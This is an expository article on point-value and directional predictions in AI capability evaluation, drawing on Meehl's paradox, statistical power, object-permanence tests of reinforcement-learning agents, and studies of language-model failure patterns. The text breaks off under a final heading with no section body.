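# Point-value and directional predictions in evaluating AI capabilities

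## What point-value and directional predictions are

An evaluation of an AI system is a test, or more often a set of tests, of what the system can do. People rarely want the score for its own sake. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that anyone who declares a system fit for a job is predicting that it will keep performing acceptably on further tasks of that kind. Universities use entrance tests to make similar predictions, since they expect good marks to go with good work later.

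Most evaluators do not state their forecast, but those who do can give it in several forms. A *point-value prediction* gives a number for a result, for example, that the system will pass 64% of a set of tasks. The measured pass rate will almost never match that number exactly, so before the test the evaluator also sets a *tolerance*, the range of results around the number that will count as a success. A *directional prediction* gives only the order of two results, for example, that the system will pass fewer tasks of one kind than of another. An *interval prediction* is between these two in precision. It gives a range, such as 55% to 75%, without preferring any value inside it. Intervals are not sharply distinct from numbers with tolerances, and evaluators score both in the same way, but a tolerance allows for measurement error, while an interval is wide because the theory behind it cannot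 predict the result more precisely.

A simple case is testing for *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests software agents for it in Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena where an agent earns points by collecting coloured objects. In the Grid task, the agent stands at the top of a ramp and watches a reward drop into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. It must then go down and drop into the same hole. The hole hides the reward in the test version, while in the control version the holes are shallow enough that the reward stays in view. A *control task* matches the test task in everything except the demand under study.

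Voudouris and colleagues expected that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (neural networks that learn by trial and error from rewards) would do well only where the target stayed visible. This is a directional prediction, and the results for one of their best agents clearly matched it. That agent, trained with an algorithm called Dreamer-v3, passed 169 of 240 Grid tasks with a visible target (70.42%) and 11 of 192 with a hidden target (5.73%). Thirty children aged four to seven did about equally well on both, at 70.83% and 69.18%.

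The agent's result satisfied the directional prediction by about 65 percentage points, but a gap of 15 points would also have counted as a success. Suppose someone had made a point-value prediction of 64%, give or take 3 points, for the children on the hidden-target tasks. The children's 69.18% is outside that tolerance, so the prediction would have failed, even though most people would call it a good guess.

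Claims in AI research are usually directional. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some typical regularities: more computing power tends to improve performance, and models retrained on new data forget what they learned before. According to the paper, these hold mostly within closely related settings, and the field has few theories that extrapolate reliably to distant ones. It therefore matters how strongly a successful directional prediction supports the theory behind it.

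### Meehl's paradox

The best-known view, from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, is that a successful directional prediction gives a theory little support, and less as experiments improve. *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967) compares how better measurement affects a theory in the two sciences.

A physicist typically derives a number from a theory and then measures it. With a crude instrument, the tolerance has to be wide, so a wrong theory's number may well fall inside it by chance. A finer instrument narrows the tolerance. A wrong theory is then less likely to pass, so passing is stronger evidence that a theory is right.

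Psychologists typically use a theory to predict only that one group will score higher than another. The standard procedure is to test a *null hypothesis*, which is that the groups do not differ or that they differ in the opposite direction. Researchers reject the null hypothesis if the observed difference would be rare, usually occurring less than 5% of the time, if that hypothesis were true. The *power* of such a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. More subjects and cleaner measurements increase power, making smaller differences detectable.

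That is a problem because, Meehl argued, almost no true differences are exactly zero. A person's score on any task depends on many things, and two groups would be exactly equal only if all of these matched or cancelled out. His evidence came from a sample of more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, which he was analysing with David Lykken. They took 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religious preference, interest in woodworking and liking for school, and found a statistically significant association in 91% of the pairs. Meehl conceded that the argument is less compelling for true experiments, where the researcher assigns subjects to conditions at random, but he still thought it strong because almost any treatment affects arousal or attention a little. He was ready to predict that, given a large enough sample, hungry people would differ from well-fed ones in how fast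 they name colours.

He then imagined two urns, one holding every possible theory in some part of psychology and the other every possible experiment. Someone draws one of each at random and declares the theory successful if the experimental group outscores the control group. The theory has nothing to do with the experiment, but the two groups always differ somewhat, and the difference favours the experimental group half the time. As statistical power approaches 100%, the test detects whatever difference exists, so the theory's chance of success approaches one half. Meehl compared this to praising a weather theory for predicting rain on 17 April in a month when it rains every other day.

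The argument mostly carries over to AI systems. Two models with different training data, or one model under two differently worded prompts, will hardly ever have exactly the same true pass rate. The exceptions occur at very low or very high pass rates. For example, one agent in the object-permanence study passed none of the Grid tasks, visible or hidden, so the measured difference between the two kinds was exactly zero. Elsewhere, AI evaluators are more exposed to the paradox than psychologists are, because AI systems don't get tired and can be given many more tasks. Voudouris and colleagues gave each agent 4,202 tasks but had time to give the children only about 50.

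### A gap of one point

Suppose two models have true pass rates near 64% that differ by one percentage point, and each answers its own random sample of *n* independent questions. The evaluator runs a one-sided test at the 5% level, announcing a difference only when the gap in the predicted direction is so large that equally good models would produce it less than 5% of the time. How large must *n* be for the test to detect the gap 80% of the time?

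The standard error of the measured gap is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate. The test needs the true gap *d* to exceed the sum of two margins, 1.645 standard errors for the 5% level and 0.842 for the 80% power. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.64 × 0.36 / 0.01² ≈ 28,500 questions per model.

(If both models answer the same questions, the evaluator usually needs fewer, because much of the chance variation in which questions are selected then affects both models alike.) With 4,202 questions per model, the size of the object-permanence battery, the test would detect the gap only about one time in four.

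The formula has no term for the theory behind a prediction, so an evaluator who picks the better model from a careful account of how it learned and one who picks it because its name comes first in the alphabet both succeed four times in five. The table compares a theory that is no better than a coin toss at predicting the direction with one that is no better than a random number between 0 and 100 at predicting a single model's pass rate. The tolerance in the fourth column is the usual 95% margin for sampling error, so a theory that implies exactly the right number passes about 95 times in 100 in every row.

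| Questions per model | Gap detected, if the direction is right | Success of a coin toss about direction | Tolerance around a 64% pass rate | Success of a random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 5% | ±9.4 points | 19% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 7% | ±3.0 points | 6% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 22% | ±0.9 points | 2% |
| 28,500 | 80% | 40% | ±0.6 points | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99% | 50% | ±0.3 points | 0.6% |

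Meehl's paradox is that, as data accumulate, the chance that a directional prediction chosen by coin toss will pass its test rises towards one half, while the chance that a point value chosen at random will pass falls towards zero.

The last column somewhat overstates how demanding point-value predictions are, because nobody who has seen similar models would guess at random between 0 and 100. Suppose that any informed person would have put the pass rate between 59% and 69%. A number drawn at random from that range would fall within 3 points of the result about 60% of the time, which makes the point-value prediction an easier test than a directional one. The width of the tolerance means little unless it is compared with the range of results people would have expected anyway, and Meehl later built that comparison into an index for grading numerical predictions.

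### What the critics and defenders added

Herbert Keuth raised an early objection in 1973, that Meehl had his probabilities wrong because a test at the 5% level cannot accept a false directional hypothesis half the time. Swoyer and Monson (1975), in *Theory Confirmation in Psychology*, answered that this confuses the hypothesis with the theory. "Model A will outscore model B" may well be true, and the test may be right to accept it, even if the theory behind the prediction is nonsense. Meehl's figure of one half is the rate at which directional predictions from such worthless theories succeed.

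They also worked through an invented study of whether prune juice makes mothers more likely to have boys. One psychologist predicts only that mothers who drink a lot of it will have more boys, and at first needs a gap of 25 points to reach significance. With ten times as many subjects, a gap of 8 points is enough, and with ten thousand times as many, a quarter of a point is enough. A second psychologist predicts a gap of exactly 25 points. In a small and noisy sample, the data are compatible with any gap from −50 to +100 points, so their agreement with the prediction is weak evidence for it. With ten thousand times as many subjects, the range narrows to between 24.25 and 25.75 points, and agreement becomes much stronger evidence.

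Swoyer and Monson recommended three kinds of prediction that psychologists could make before they were able to predict exact values. The first is an interval, which they called a "half-way house". The second is the order of several groups. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, so a blind guess is right about 4% of the time if all orders are equally likely. The third is the shape of a curve, such as a straight line with an unspecified slope. They added that a large difference has fewer plausible rival explanations than a small one. For example, an experimenter's garish tie might make subjects slightly anxious, but it is unlikely to make them very anxious.

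Behind all of this they put Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

Pr(*T* | *E*) = Pr(*T*) × Pr(*E* | *T*) / Pr(*E*).

Here *T* is the theory and *E* the result. The less likely the result was on other grounds, the smaller the denominator and the more the result raises the theory's probability. Suppose an evaluator gives a theory a 10% chance of being true, and a true theory always passes. A successful directional prediction, which a worthless theory would get right half the time, raises that probability to 18%. A successful point-value prediction with the 3-point tolerance in the table's second row, which a random number would meet 6% of the time, raises it to 65%. If the rival guesses were already confined to the ten points around 64%, the same success raises it only to 16%.

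Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, agrees with Meehl that one successful directional prediction only weakly corroborates a theory, but blames the directional prediction, where Meehl had criticized the significance test. After rejecting other proposals, Leventhal defends deriving many directional predictions from one theory and checking whether all or most of them succeed. If the predictions are independent, the probability of getting ten in a row right by luck is about one in a thousand. In AI evaluation, they often are not independent. For example, if hiding the target also makes a task longer, an agent that runs out of time will do worse on every hidden-target task, and ten successful predictions will provide little more evidence than one.

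Trafimow (2023), in *The power of directional predictions in psychology*, argues that whether a directional prediction is a convincing test depends on how obvious the prediction is, how obvious the theory is, how good the *auxiliary assumptions* are (the further premises needed to get from theory to prediction), and whether some other explanation would lead to the same direction. By this standard, "the agent will do worse when the target is hidden" is a weak test, since few people would have expected otherwise. One result in the study of agents and children went in a less obvious direction. On a task with three cups, the children passed 60.78% of the hidden-target versions and only 47.22% of the visible ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and each child played only one visible version, but a theory that had implied this direction in advance would have had a real chance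 of being wrong.

In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (January 2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman admits that he had read Meehl's paper several times as one more attack on significance tests and had missed the comparison with physics, although Meehl put it in italics in the first paragraph. He now thinks the comparison is a big deal. But he advises social scientists to build the best model they can, and to keep it until the data show how to improve it, rather than try to build physics-like models. He expects any physics-like model of human behaviour to be a gross simplification.

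A reader's comment under Gelman's post makes probably the best case for directional tests. More data do make a directional test harder for a theory to pass if the opposite direction is plausible, because a large sample will then expose a wrong prediction. In AI, for example, one might predict that an agent trained for longer, on more kinds of task, would be at least as good at the simplest tasks. Voudouris and colleagues trained one Dreamer agent on the basic tasks alone, and it passed 80.49% of them. A second agent, trained for twice as many steps and with 300 control tasks added to the basic ones, passed 9.35% of the basic tasks, so a prediction of improvement would have been wrong.

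### Three things to predict about an AI system

The examples so far have covered one agent under two conditions, two models on the same kind of question, and a single pass rate. An evaluator can make a directional or a point-value prediction in each case, but has to distinguish the cases when planning a test because they require different evidence.

The least demanding kind of prediction is **a contrast between conditions within one system**, such as the 65-point drop between visible and hidden targets. Both results come from the same agent, so anything that hampers it equally in both conditions largely cancels out. Poor steering, for example, affects its performance on visible targets too. The evaluator needs well-matched control tasks but no past results from the agent. Predicting the size of the drop, as a point-value prediction would, is harder because poor steering lowers both scores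 and leaves less room for a drop.

A prediction can also concern **one system's score on new tasks**. For example, an evaluator may have seen the Dreamer agent play the Grid task and want to know how often it will find a reward behind a wall. The forecast has to rest on what the agent did elsewhere and on some account of what the new task requires. Burden distinguishes two ways of reporting past results. A percentage on a maze test depends on which mazes were in it, whereas "solves mazes up to such a size" describes the agent and can be applied to a maze that was not in the test. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) applies this idea to object permanence by estimating an agent's abilities from its pattern of results across hidden-target and control tasks. A University of Cambridge team published a related method in *Nature* in April 2026. According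 to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the team draws up an "ability profile" of a model and uses it to predict success on tasks the model has never encountered.

The remaining case is **a new system's score on known tasks**. Suppose a developer is about to train a larger agent and wants to know how it will do on the Grid task. Many other agents have played it, so the difficulty of the tasks is known. The new agent does not exist yet, so the developer has to reason from earlier agents and a few facts about the new one, such as how much computing power will go into its training. "It will do better than the last one" is a directional prediction, and the regularity about computing power gives it some support. Predicting "It will pass 64%" requires fitting a curve to the earlier results and assuming that the new agent will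 fall on it. The two Dreamer agents, which scored 80.49% and 9.35%, shared an algorithm but differed in their training, so that assumption may not hold.

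## Deriving a prediction from a claim about a capability

"This agent tracks hidden objects" is a claim about a capability. It mentions no task or score, so nobody can check it directly. An evaluator has to work out something observable that should happen if the claim is true, then check whether it happens. This is the *hypothetico-deductive method*, and it is less common in AI than one might expect. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* describes researchers as usually starting from a baseline they can reproduce and exploring from there, so most of their successes are discoveries and few are confirmed predictions.

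Nothing observable follows from the claim alone. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, wrote the full derivation as

(*T* · *A* · *C*) → *O*

Here *T* is the theory, *A* the auxiliary assumptions, *C* the conditions of the particular experiment (the equipment worked, the staff followed their instructions) and *O* the observation. The arrow means that if *T*, *A* and *C* are all true, *O* must occur. If *O* does not occur, at least one of the three is false, but we cannot deduce which. If *O* does occur, *T* may still be false, because a false theory can imply a true result.

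Meehl gives the example of a psychologist who wants to know whether social fear affects visual perception. The psychologist uses a questionnaire to pick shy young men and tells a research assistant to make them anxious. If the men's perception does not change, fear may have no effect on it, but it could also be that the questionnaire does not measure shyness, the assistant did not frighten anyone, or someone added up the scores wrongly. Meehl thought this problem was worse for psychologists than for physicists. Physicists use a cyclotron to test largely the same physics that explains how it works, whereas a theory of fear implies nothing about whether a questionnaire is valid. AI evaluators are mostly in the psychologist's position, since no theory of object permanence implies that a particular neural network can steer.

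### The premises behind one task

To get from "this agent tracks hidden objects" to a prediction about the Grid task, where the agent has to drop into the same hole as the reward, an evaluator needs at least these premises:

- The agent can see the reward fall and can tell the holes apart.
- It can steer down the ramp and into the hole it is heading for, within the time limit.
- Reaching the reward earns it points, and its training has taught it to pursue rewards.
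- It will set off towards a reward that is out of view.
- The hole really does hide the reward, and the software records successes correctly.

Together with the claim, these premises imply that the agent will find the reward more often than one that drops into a hole at random.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* tests its method on 30 synthetic agents, and two of the types show how inferring a capability from performance can go wrong in each direction. "Achilles heel" agents have object permanence but are weak in some other ability, so they can fail a hidden-object task. "Fraudsters" lack object permanence but behave in a sophisticated way that looks like it. In the Grid task, for instance, an agent could keep facing the spot where the reward vanished and walk straight ahead without remembering the reward.

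The control version of the task, with shallow holes, checks several of the premises at once. The Dreamer agent that Voudouris and colleagues tested passed 70.42% of the tasks with a visible target, so it could usually see, steer and pursue. It passed only 5.73% of the tasks with a hidden target. An agent that always dropped into one hole at random would succeed more often, 25% of the time with 4 holes and 8.3% with 12, so the Dreamer agent was probably not guessing between holes and may often have entered none of them. The control tasks don't test whether the agent will set off towards something it cannot see, because the reward never leaves its view. The result is therefore good evidence that the agent does not find hidden rewards, but weaker evidence that it fails because it cannot track them.

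### What a number needs

An evaluator can derive a contrast from the premises above, but not a number. The premises don't specify how often an agent that "can steer" reaches the hole it is heading for, or how often an agent that "tracks hidden objects" remembers the right one. Even an evaluator who knew both figures would still need a rule for combining them, which the premises don't provide.

Suppose that the agent reaches the hole it is heading for with probability *s*. It remembers the right hole with probability *m*, and otherwise it picks one of the *k* holes at random. If remembering and steering do not affect each other, then

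P(success) = *s* × (*m* + (1 − *m*)/*k*)

The visible-target tasks give an estimate of 0.704 for the Dreamer agent's *s*. With that value, the formula gives the following pass rates.

| Probability of remembering the hole | 4 holes | 8 holes | 12 holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 9% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 40% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 64% | 64% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

This formula is a simple *linking function*, which turns capability levels and task demands into a probability of success. Multiplying the probabilities is an assumption. If an agent's weakest ability alone determined its success, an agent that remembers the hole 90% of the time and steers correctly 70.4% of the time would pass 70% of the tasks. That is outside a 3-point tolerance around 64%, and the idea of tracking hidden objects doesn't favour either rule. A failed point-value prediction therefore has at least one more possible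 explanation than a failed directional one, which is that the linking function is wrong. The formula does add a second directional prediction, that the number of holes should matter a lot for an agent that guesses and hardly at all for one that remembers.

Meehl got a number out of a theory of schizophrenia in much the same way. He conjectured that a single dominant gene predisposes people to the illness, in which case about half of patients' parents and siblings should carry it. He could not observe the gene, so he considered a psychological test sign that appears in a proportion *p*ₛ of carriers and *p*ₙ of non-carriers. The proportion of relatives showing the sign should then be

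*p*₊ = ½*p*ₛ + ½*p*ₙ

If the sign appeared in 80% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers, 45% of the relatives should show it. Only the assumption that half the relatives are carriers comes from the theory. The other two figures have to come from earlier studies of other groups, such as healthy twins of schizophrenics, and Meehl admitted that these groups were all biased in ways he could not measure. He proposed taking a rough average and accepting a rough prediction.

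Such estimates do not transfer well between settings. Meehl imagines a test that correlates 0.50 with social class among schoolchildren in Duluth, as some theory predicted, and 0.34 among Chicano students in Tucson. He doubts that anyone could draw a theoretical conclusion from the difference. An evaluator who measures steering in an open arena similarly risks error by using the figure for a cluttered one.

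### Making rival accounts disagree

A successful prediction is weak evidence for an explanation if competing explanations imply the same result. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) illustrates this with the history of learned helplessness. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier exposed dogs to shocks they could not stop. When the same dogs later received shocks they could end, they did not escape. For decades the standard account was that the animals had learned that their actions made no difference. But passivity may instead be an animal's default response to prolonged shock, which it learns to suppress when it can end the shocks. Both accounts imply the same behaviour in every shock experiment, so more of these experiments could not decide between them.

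The default-passivity and learned-expectation accounts lead to different predictions about an animal that has control while its ventral medial prefrontal cortex is silenced. On the default-passivity account, that region suppresses passivity, so silencing it should leave the animal passive later despite its control. On the learned-expectation account, a rat that can end its shocks learns nothing harmful and needs no protection, so silencing the region should make no difference. A team that included Maier silenced the region in rats while they were ending their shocks by turning a wheel. A day later, in a new escape task, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control. Seligman and Maier themselves came to accept the default-passivity account.

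Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment on AI agents to test two accounts of compulsive behaviour. An agent learns to earn a reward by responding to a cue, the experimenter makes the reward worthless, and the agent keeps responding. The agent may have a poor record of which response earns which reward (a deficit in goal-directed control), or the link from cue to response may have become so strong that it overrides the agent's knowledge (excess habit). In a table, Schulz and Scheuber derive a prediction from each account for three tests.

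| Test | Deficit in goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief with extended training | The agent keeps responding after either | It keeps responding only after extended training |
| Test which response earns which reward | Its knowledge is poor | Its knowledge is intact |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | It still keeps responding | It stops responding for worthless rewards |

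All six predictions are directional or qualitative, but the accounts disagree in every row of the table, so any clear result counts against one of them. Schulz and Scheuber took the predictions from publications by each account's proponents so that readers can check them. They note that an account read loosely enough fits any result. The table also relies on the auxiliary assumption that the agent has separable goal-directed and habit components, without which nobody can run the silencing test.

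Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about habits, anxiety and helplessness, and may produce the predicted behaviour just by continuing its input as that text would suggest. Schulz and Scheuber therefore recommend asking models from other developers to forecast the result before the experiment. If the forecasts get its direction and approximate size right, researchers cannot tell from the result whether a psychological process or a continuation of text produced it. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a 2025 study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after a relaxation text. Three other models, asked how a person would score, predicted the direction and size of both changes.

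Under their rule, a successful prediction does not support an account if the forecasts anticipated the success, but a failed prediction counts against the account whatever the forecasts were. This will discard some good evidence, which they accept in order to avoid being fooled. The standard appears to be hard to meet. They found 43 published studies, including one of their own, that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. Only three compared a named account with its rivals, and none of those was conclusive.

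Evaluators can also derive a prediction from the claim that an agent remembers hidden objects. An agent that remembers the reward and an agent that keeps facing the place where it vanished both pass the Grid task. If the route forces them to turn away from the hole, only the agent that remembers the reward should still reach it.

### Predictions from a training objective

Predictions can also come from what a system's developers trained it to do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the fact that a language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of Internet text. They compare this to biology, where one can guess that a bird that survives on thousands of buried seeds will have an excellent memory for places. From next-word prediction they derived three claims about tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher:

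- Models do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones.
- They do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.
- They sometimes do better when the input is a likely piece of text, but this matters less than the likelihood of the answer.

The derivation for likely answers goes as follows. A model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, which by Bayes' theorem is the output that maximizes P(input | output) × P(output). In decoding, only one output really fits the input, so P(output) should drop out. The authors then add an auxiliary assumption, that the model has learned the fit between inputs and outputs imperfectly, so several outputs still seem possible to some degree. Suppose a model gives P(input | output) as 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.1 for a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is a hundred times more common. The wrong sentence then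 wins by about eleven to one. (The authors do not claim that models carry out this calculation, only that it describes the problem they face.)

The rival account is that a model has learned the procedure. Someone who can decode a message by moving each letter back 13 places can presumably do it with 2 places, and with any sentence, so this account implies equal accuracy across versions of a task and across sentences. GPT-4's accuracy varied with both. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. In one failure, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" and GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It reversed 97% of word lists correctly when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely. It correctly translated 42% of sentences into ordinary Pig Latin and 23% into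 a rare variant.

The third claim was riskier than the others because it ranks two effects by size. In the cipher tasks, the likelihood of the input changed GPT-4's accuracy by 10 points (21% against 11%) and did not significantly change GPT-3.5's. That fits the prediction, although a score that starts at 21% has little room to fall.

The paper handles its auxiliary assumptions well. A critic could say that these models may fail at ciphers because they process text in chunks of several letters and so cannot spell. But when tested on spelling 1,000 words, both models got over 99.7% right. The paper also makes only claims of the form "X is harder than Y". A claim that models *cannot* do a task would require trying every way of prompting them, whereas a comparison only requires treating both conditions alike. The theory does not predict how far accuracy drops, because that depends on how imperfectly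 a given model has learned the fit between inputs and outputs, which nobody had measured.

A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the GPT-4 tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. o1-preview still did better when the correct answer was a likely one, with cipher accuracy ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The effect of common tasks seemed to have disappeared, since o1-preview scored about equally on the common and rare versions of all five tasks.

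Two of the tasks were made harder because they may have become too easy to show a difference. In the new sorting task, every word began with the letter *i*, and o1-preview did better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. In the new cipher task, the answers were less likely, and it did better at the common cipher than at the rare one. The amount of hidden reasoning partly fit the same pattern. o1-preview wrote far more of it when forming acronyms from the second letters of words, the rare version, than from the first letters, even though it was almost always right on both. Three of the five tasks showed no such difference in the amount of reasoning.

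The prediction about likely answers held for o1 despite the change in training, and the prediction about common tasks held with a qualification. It is less clear how much this supports the theory. According to the introduction of the paper on o1, training for reasoning might weaken these effects, while next-word prediction, which was probably still part of o1's training, might preserve them. The theory would therefore have been compatible with either outcome. The test also covered only one 2024 model, so later reasoning models may behave differently.

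### Can the scaling hypothesis fail?

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) raises a more serious version of this problem. The scaling hypothesis is that AI systems gain cognitive ability as developers use more computing power to train them. The paper divides this hypothesis into a weak and a strong claim.

The weak claim is about loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data that it did not see in training. It holds that loss falls with computing power *x* along a power law, *y* = *ax*ᵏ. Early measurements put the exponent *k* between −0.07 and −0.35, depending on the task. Ten times the computing power would then reduce loss by about 15% at one end of that range and 55% at the other. Loss could also stop falling, as some critics expect, so the claim can turn out false. (Its defenders would still have auxiliary assumptions to blame, such as the quality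 of the data.)

The strong claim is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that this is unfalsifiable because it does not specify which abilities will emerge or when. They want proponents to name the exact abilities before anyone trains the larger model.

The critics are right that no number of disappointing models can refute the claim that "some new ability will appear at some larger scale", since there is always a larger model to train. But their remedy asks for more than is necessary, because a testable prediction doesn't have to name the exact ability. An insurer cannot say which houses will burn down next year, but can estimate how many will, and that estimate can be wrong. Similarly, a proponent could list 200 tasks on which current models score close to zero and predict that a model trained with ten times the computing power will score above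 80% on at least ten of them. This prediction could easily fail, yet it is consistent with individual abilities being unpredictable. The strong claim needs added premises to imply anything observable, but by Meehl's formula so does every theory. Critics can fairly complain that its proponents have not committed to any such premises.

One of those premises has to be the scoring rule. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues in which apparent jumps in the arithmetic ability of GPT models disappeared under a different metric. If an answer consists of ten symbols and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 95% per symbol, that rises to 60%. The same improvement looks like a leap to an evaluator who marks only whole answers, but steady to one who counts correct symbols. Part of the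 strong claim is therefore already testable, because "this ability appeared suddenly" describes a particular curve, and whether it was true for arithmetic depended on the metric.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also worry that nobody knows whether tests designed for humans measure the same abilities in machines. Researchers can avoid this problem by predicting scores instead of abilities, but a correct prediction then supports only a claim about scores.

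### After a miss

When a predicted result does not appear, the evaluator first has to consider chance, since a test with 80% power misses a real difference one time in five. If the sample was large enough to make that unlikely, it makes sense to start with the premises that are easiest to check. These are usually the conditions of the experiment, such as whether the software recorded successes correctly and whether the target was really hidden. The evaluator can then check the auxiliary assumptions about the system's other abilities, and question the hypothesis last.

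How strongly a failed prediction counts against a hypothesis depends on how confident the evaluator is in the auxiliary assumptions and the conditions. Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident in the hypothesis, 60% confident in the auxiliary assumptions and 95% confident in the conditions, and that the prediction fails whenever any of them is false. If the three are independent, all are true with probability 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.95, or 46%, so the chance of a miss is 54%. After a miss, the probability that the hypothesis is false is 0.2/0.544, or 37%, while the probability that the auxiliary assumptions are false is 74%. If separate checks had made the evaluator 99% confident in both the assumptions and the conditions, the same miss would make the hypothesis 93% likely to be false.

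The checks have to be strong to have this effect. Meehl criticized psychologists for calling a questionnaire valid because it correlates 0.40 with the trait it is meant to measure. Such a questionnaire shares only 16% of its variance with the trait. If two questionnaires like this correlate with each other, the correlation may have nothing to do with either trait. If a model passes a spelling test 99.9% of the time, it is much harder to blame a failed prediction on poor spelling.

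All the entries in the *Fragile Families Challenge*, a competition to predict how young people's lives would turn out, predicted poorly, and some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are unpredictable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) points out that the sample may have been too small, or the data may have lacked the features that matter. The paper recommends four steps for making a claim based on benchmark scores: state the claim, list the conditions under which the scores would support it, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the claim to fit that evidence. After an agent fails the Grid task, for example, these steps might narrow "the agent has no object permanence" to "the agent does not retrieve rewards that drop out of sight in front of it".

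Revising a premise is harder to justify when the purpose is to save the hypothesis. Meehl noticed that a researcher who credits the theory after a success but blames the auxiliary assumptions after a failure is playing "heads I win, tails you lose". He thought this was still reasonable if the prediction was a risky number. A false theory would produce the right number only if its error almost exactly cancelled an unrelated error in the auxiliary assumptions, so a success is evidence for all the premises together. A worthless theory gets a directional prediction right about half the time, so a researcher who makes only directional predictions has less justification for explaining away failures.

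Meehl (1990) later asked whether a theory is close enough to the truth to be worth amending, or whether researchers should "give it up as a bad job". The blogger ohexel (2025), in *Appraising and Amending Theories*, summarizes Meehl's answer from another 1990 paper. A theory is worth saving if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions, and the changes should follow from its core and leave it intact. It is also reasonable to require that a change lead to a new prediction that could fail.

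The o1-preview tests mostly meet this standard. If the tasks were too easy to show the difference, harder ones should bring it back, and that prediction could have failed. The researchers had also written in 2023 that they expected the effects only where models make errors, so they did not invent this condition to rescue the theory. But if the harder tasks had shown no difference either, they could have asked for even harder ones, and at some point this would only have protected the theory from being refuted. Fixing in advance how low accuracy has to be for the test to count would prevent this.

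Someone might likewise defend the Dreamer agent by saying that it remembers where the reward went but never sets off towards things it cannot see. An evaluator could test this defence by training the agent further on tasks where it has to search for a reward that it was never shown, which would teach it to search without teaching it to remember. If the defence is right, the agent should then go to the correct hole in the Grid task more often than chance. If it searches the holes at random, the defence is hard to maintain.

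## Building a test battery for directional predictions

Evaluators can rule out many such defences in advance by using a *test battery*, a set of tasks chosen together so that the result on one limits the possible explanations for the result on another. Most AI benchmarks were not built this way. Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and colleagues (2022), introducing a workshop on AI evaluation, wrote that most of the benchmarks they discussed were not theory-driven. These benchmarks therefore had very limited *construct validity*, meaning that a good score might not reflect the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Animal psychologists have worked on this problem for more than a century, and the battery described below borrows their methods.

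### A horse and some dogs

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, believed that Hans could calculate, and a committee of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questions whose answers the questioner did not know. Hans nearly always got these wrong, and he also failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Questioners who knew the answer leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up, without noticing it, when the count reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them move.

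Repeating ordinary demonstrations could not have revealed that Hans was watching people rather than calculating, because both methods give the same answers when the questioner knows the answer. Pfungst kept the arithmetic the same and changed only what the questioner knew or what Hans could see.

Tests of object permanence have a similar problem, because dogs seem able to pass a common one without working out where the hidden object is. The experimenter puts a toy in a small container, carries the container behind one of several boxes, tips the toy out there and shows the dog the empty container. In experiments published in 2004, Emma Collier-Baker and colleagues varied where the container ended up, and the dogs did well only if it was left next to the right box. They were apparently going to whichever box was nearest the container.

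A container can also make dogs look less capable than they are. In 2009, Holly Miller and colleagues hid a treat in one of two containers at the ends of a beam and rotated the beam while the dogs watched. The dogs failed after a half turn, which puts the empty container where the full one had been. They found the treat after a quarter turn, which moves both containers to new places. They failed the quarter turn when they could not see which way the beam turned, so they were not just smelling the food. A researcher who tried only the half turn would have concluded that dogs cannot follow a hidden object when its container moves.

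Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that researchers who run psychological tests on AI can overstate or understate how similar a system is to humans and other animals. They can overstate the similarity only if the system can pass the tests by a shortcut, and understate it only if an obstacle unrelated to the ability can make the system fail. The evaluator has to add different tasks to guard against each error.

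### Isolating one demand

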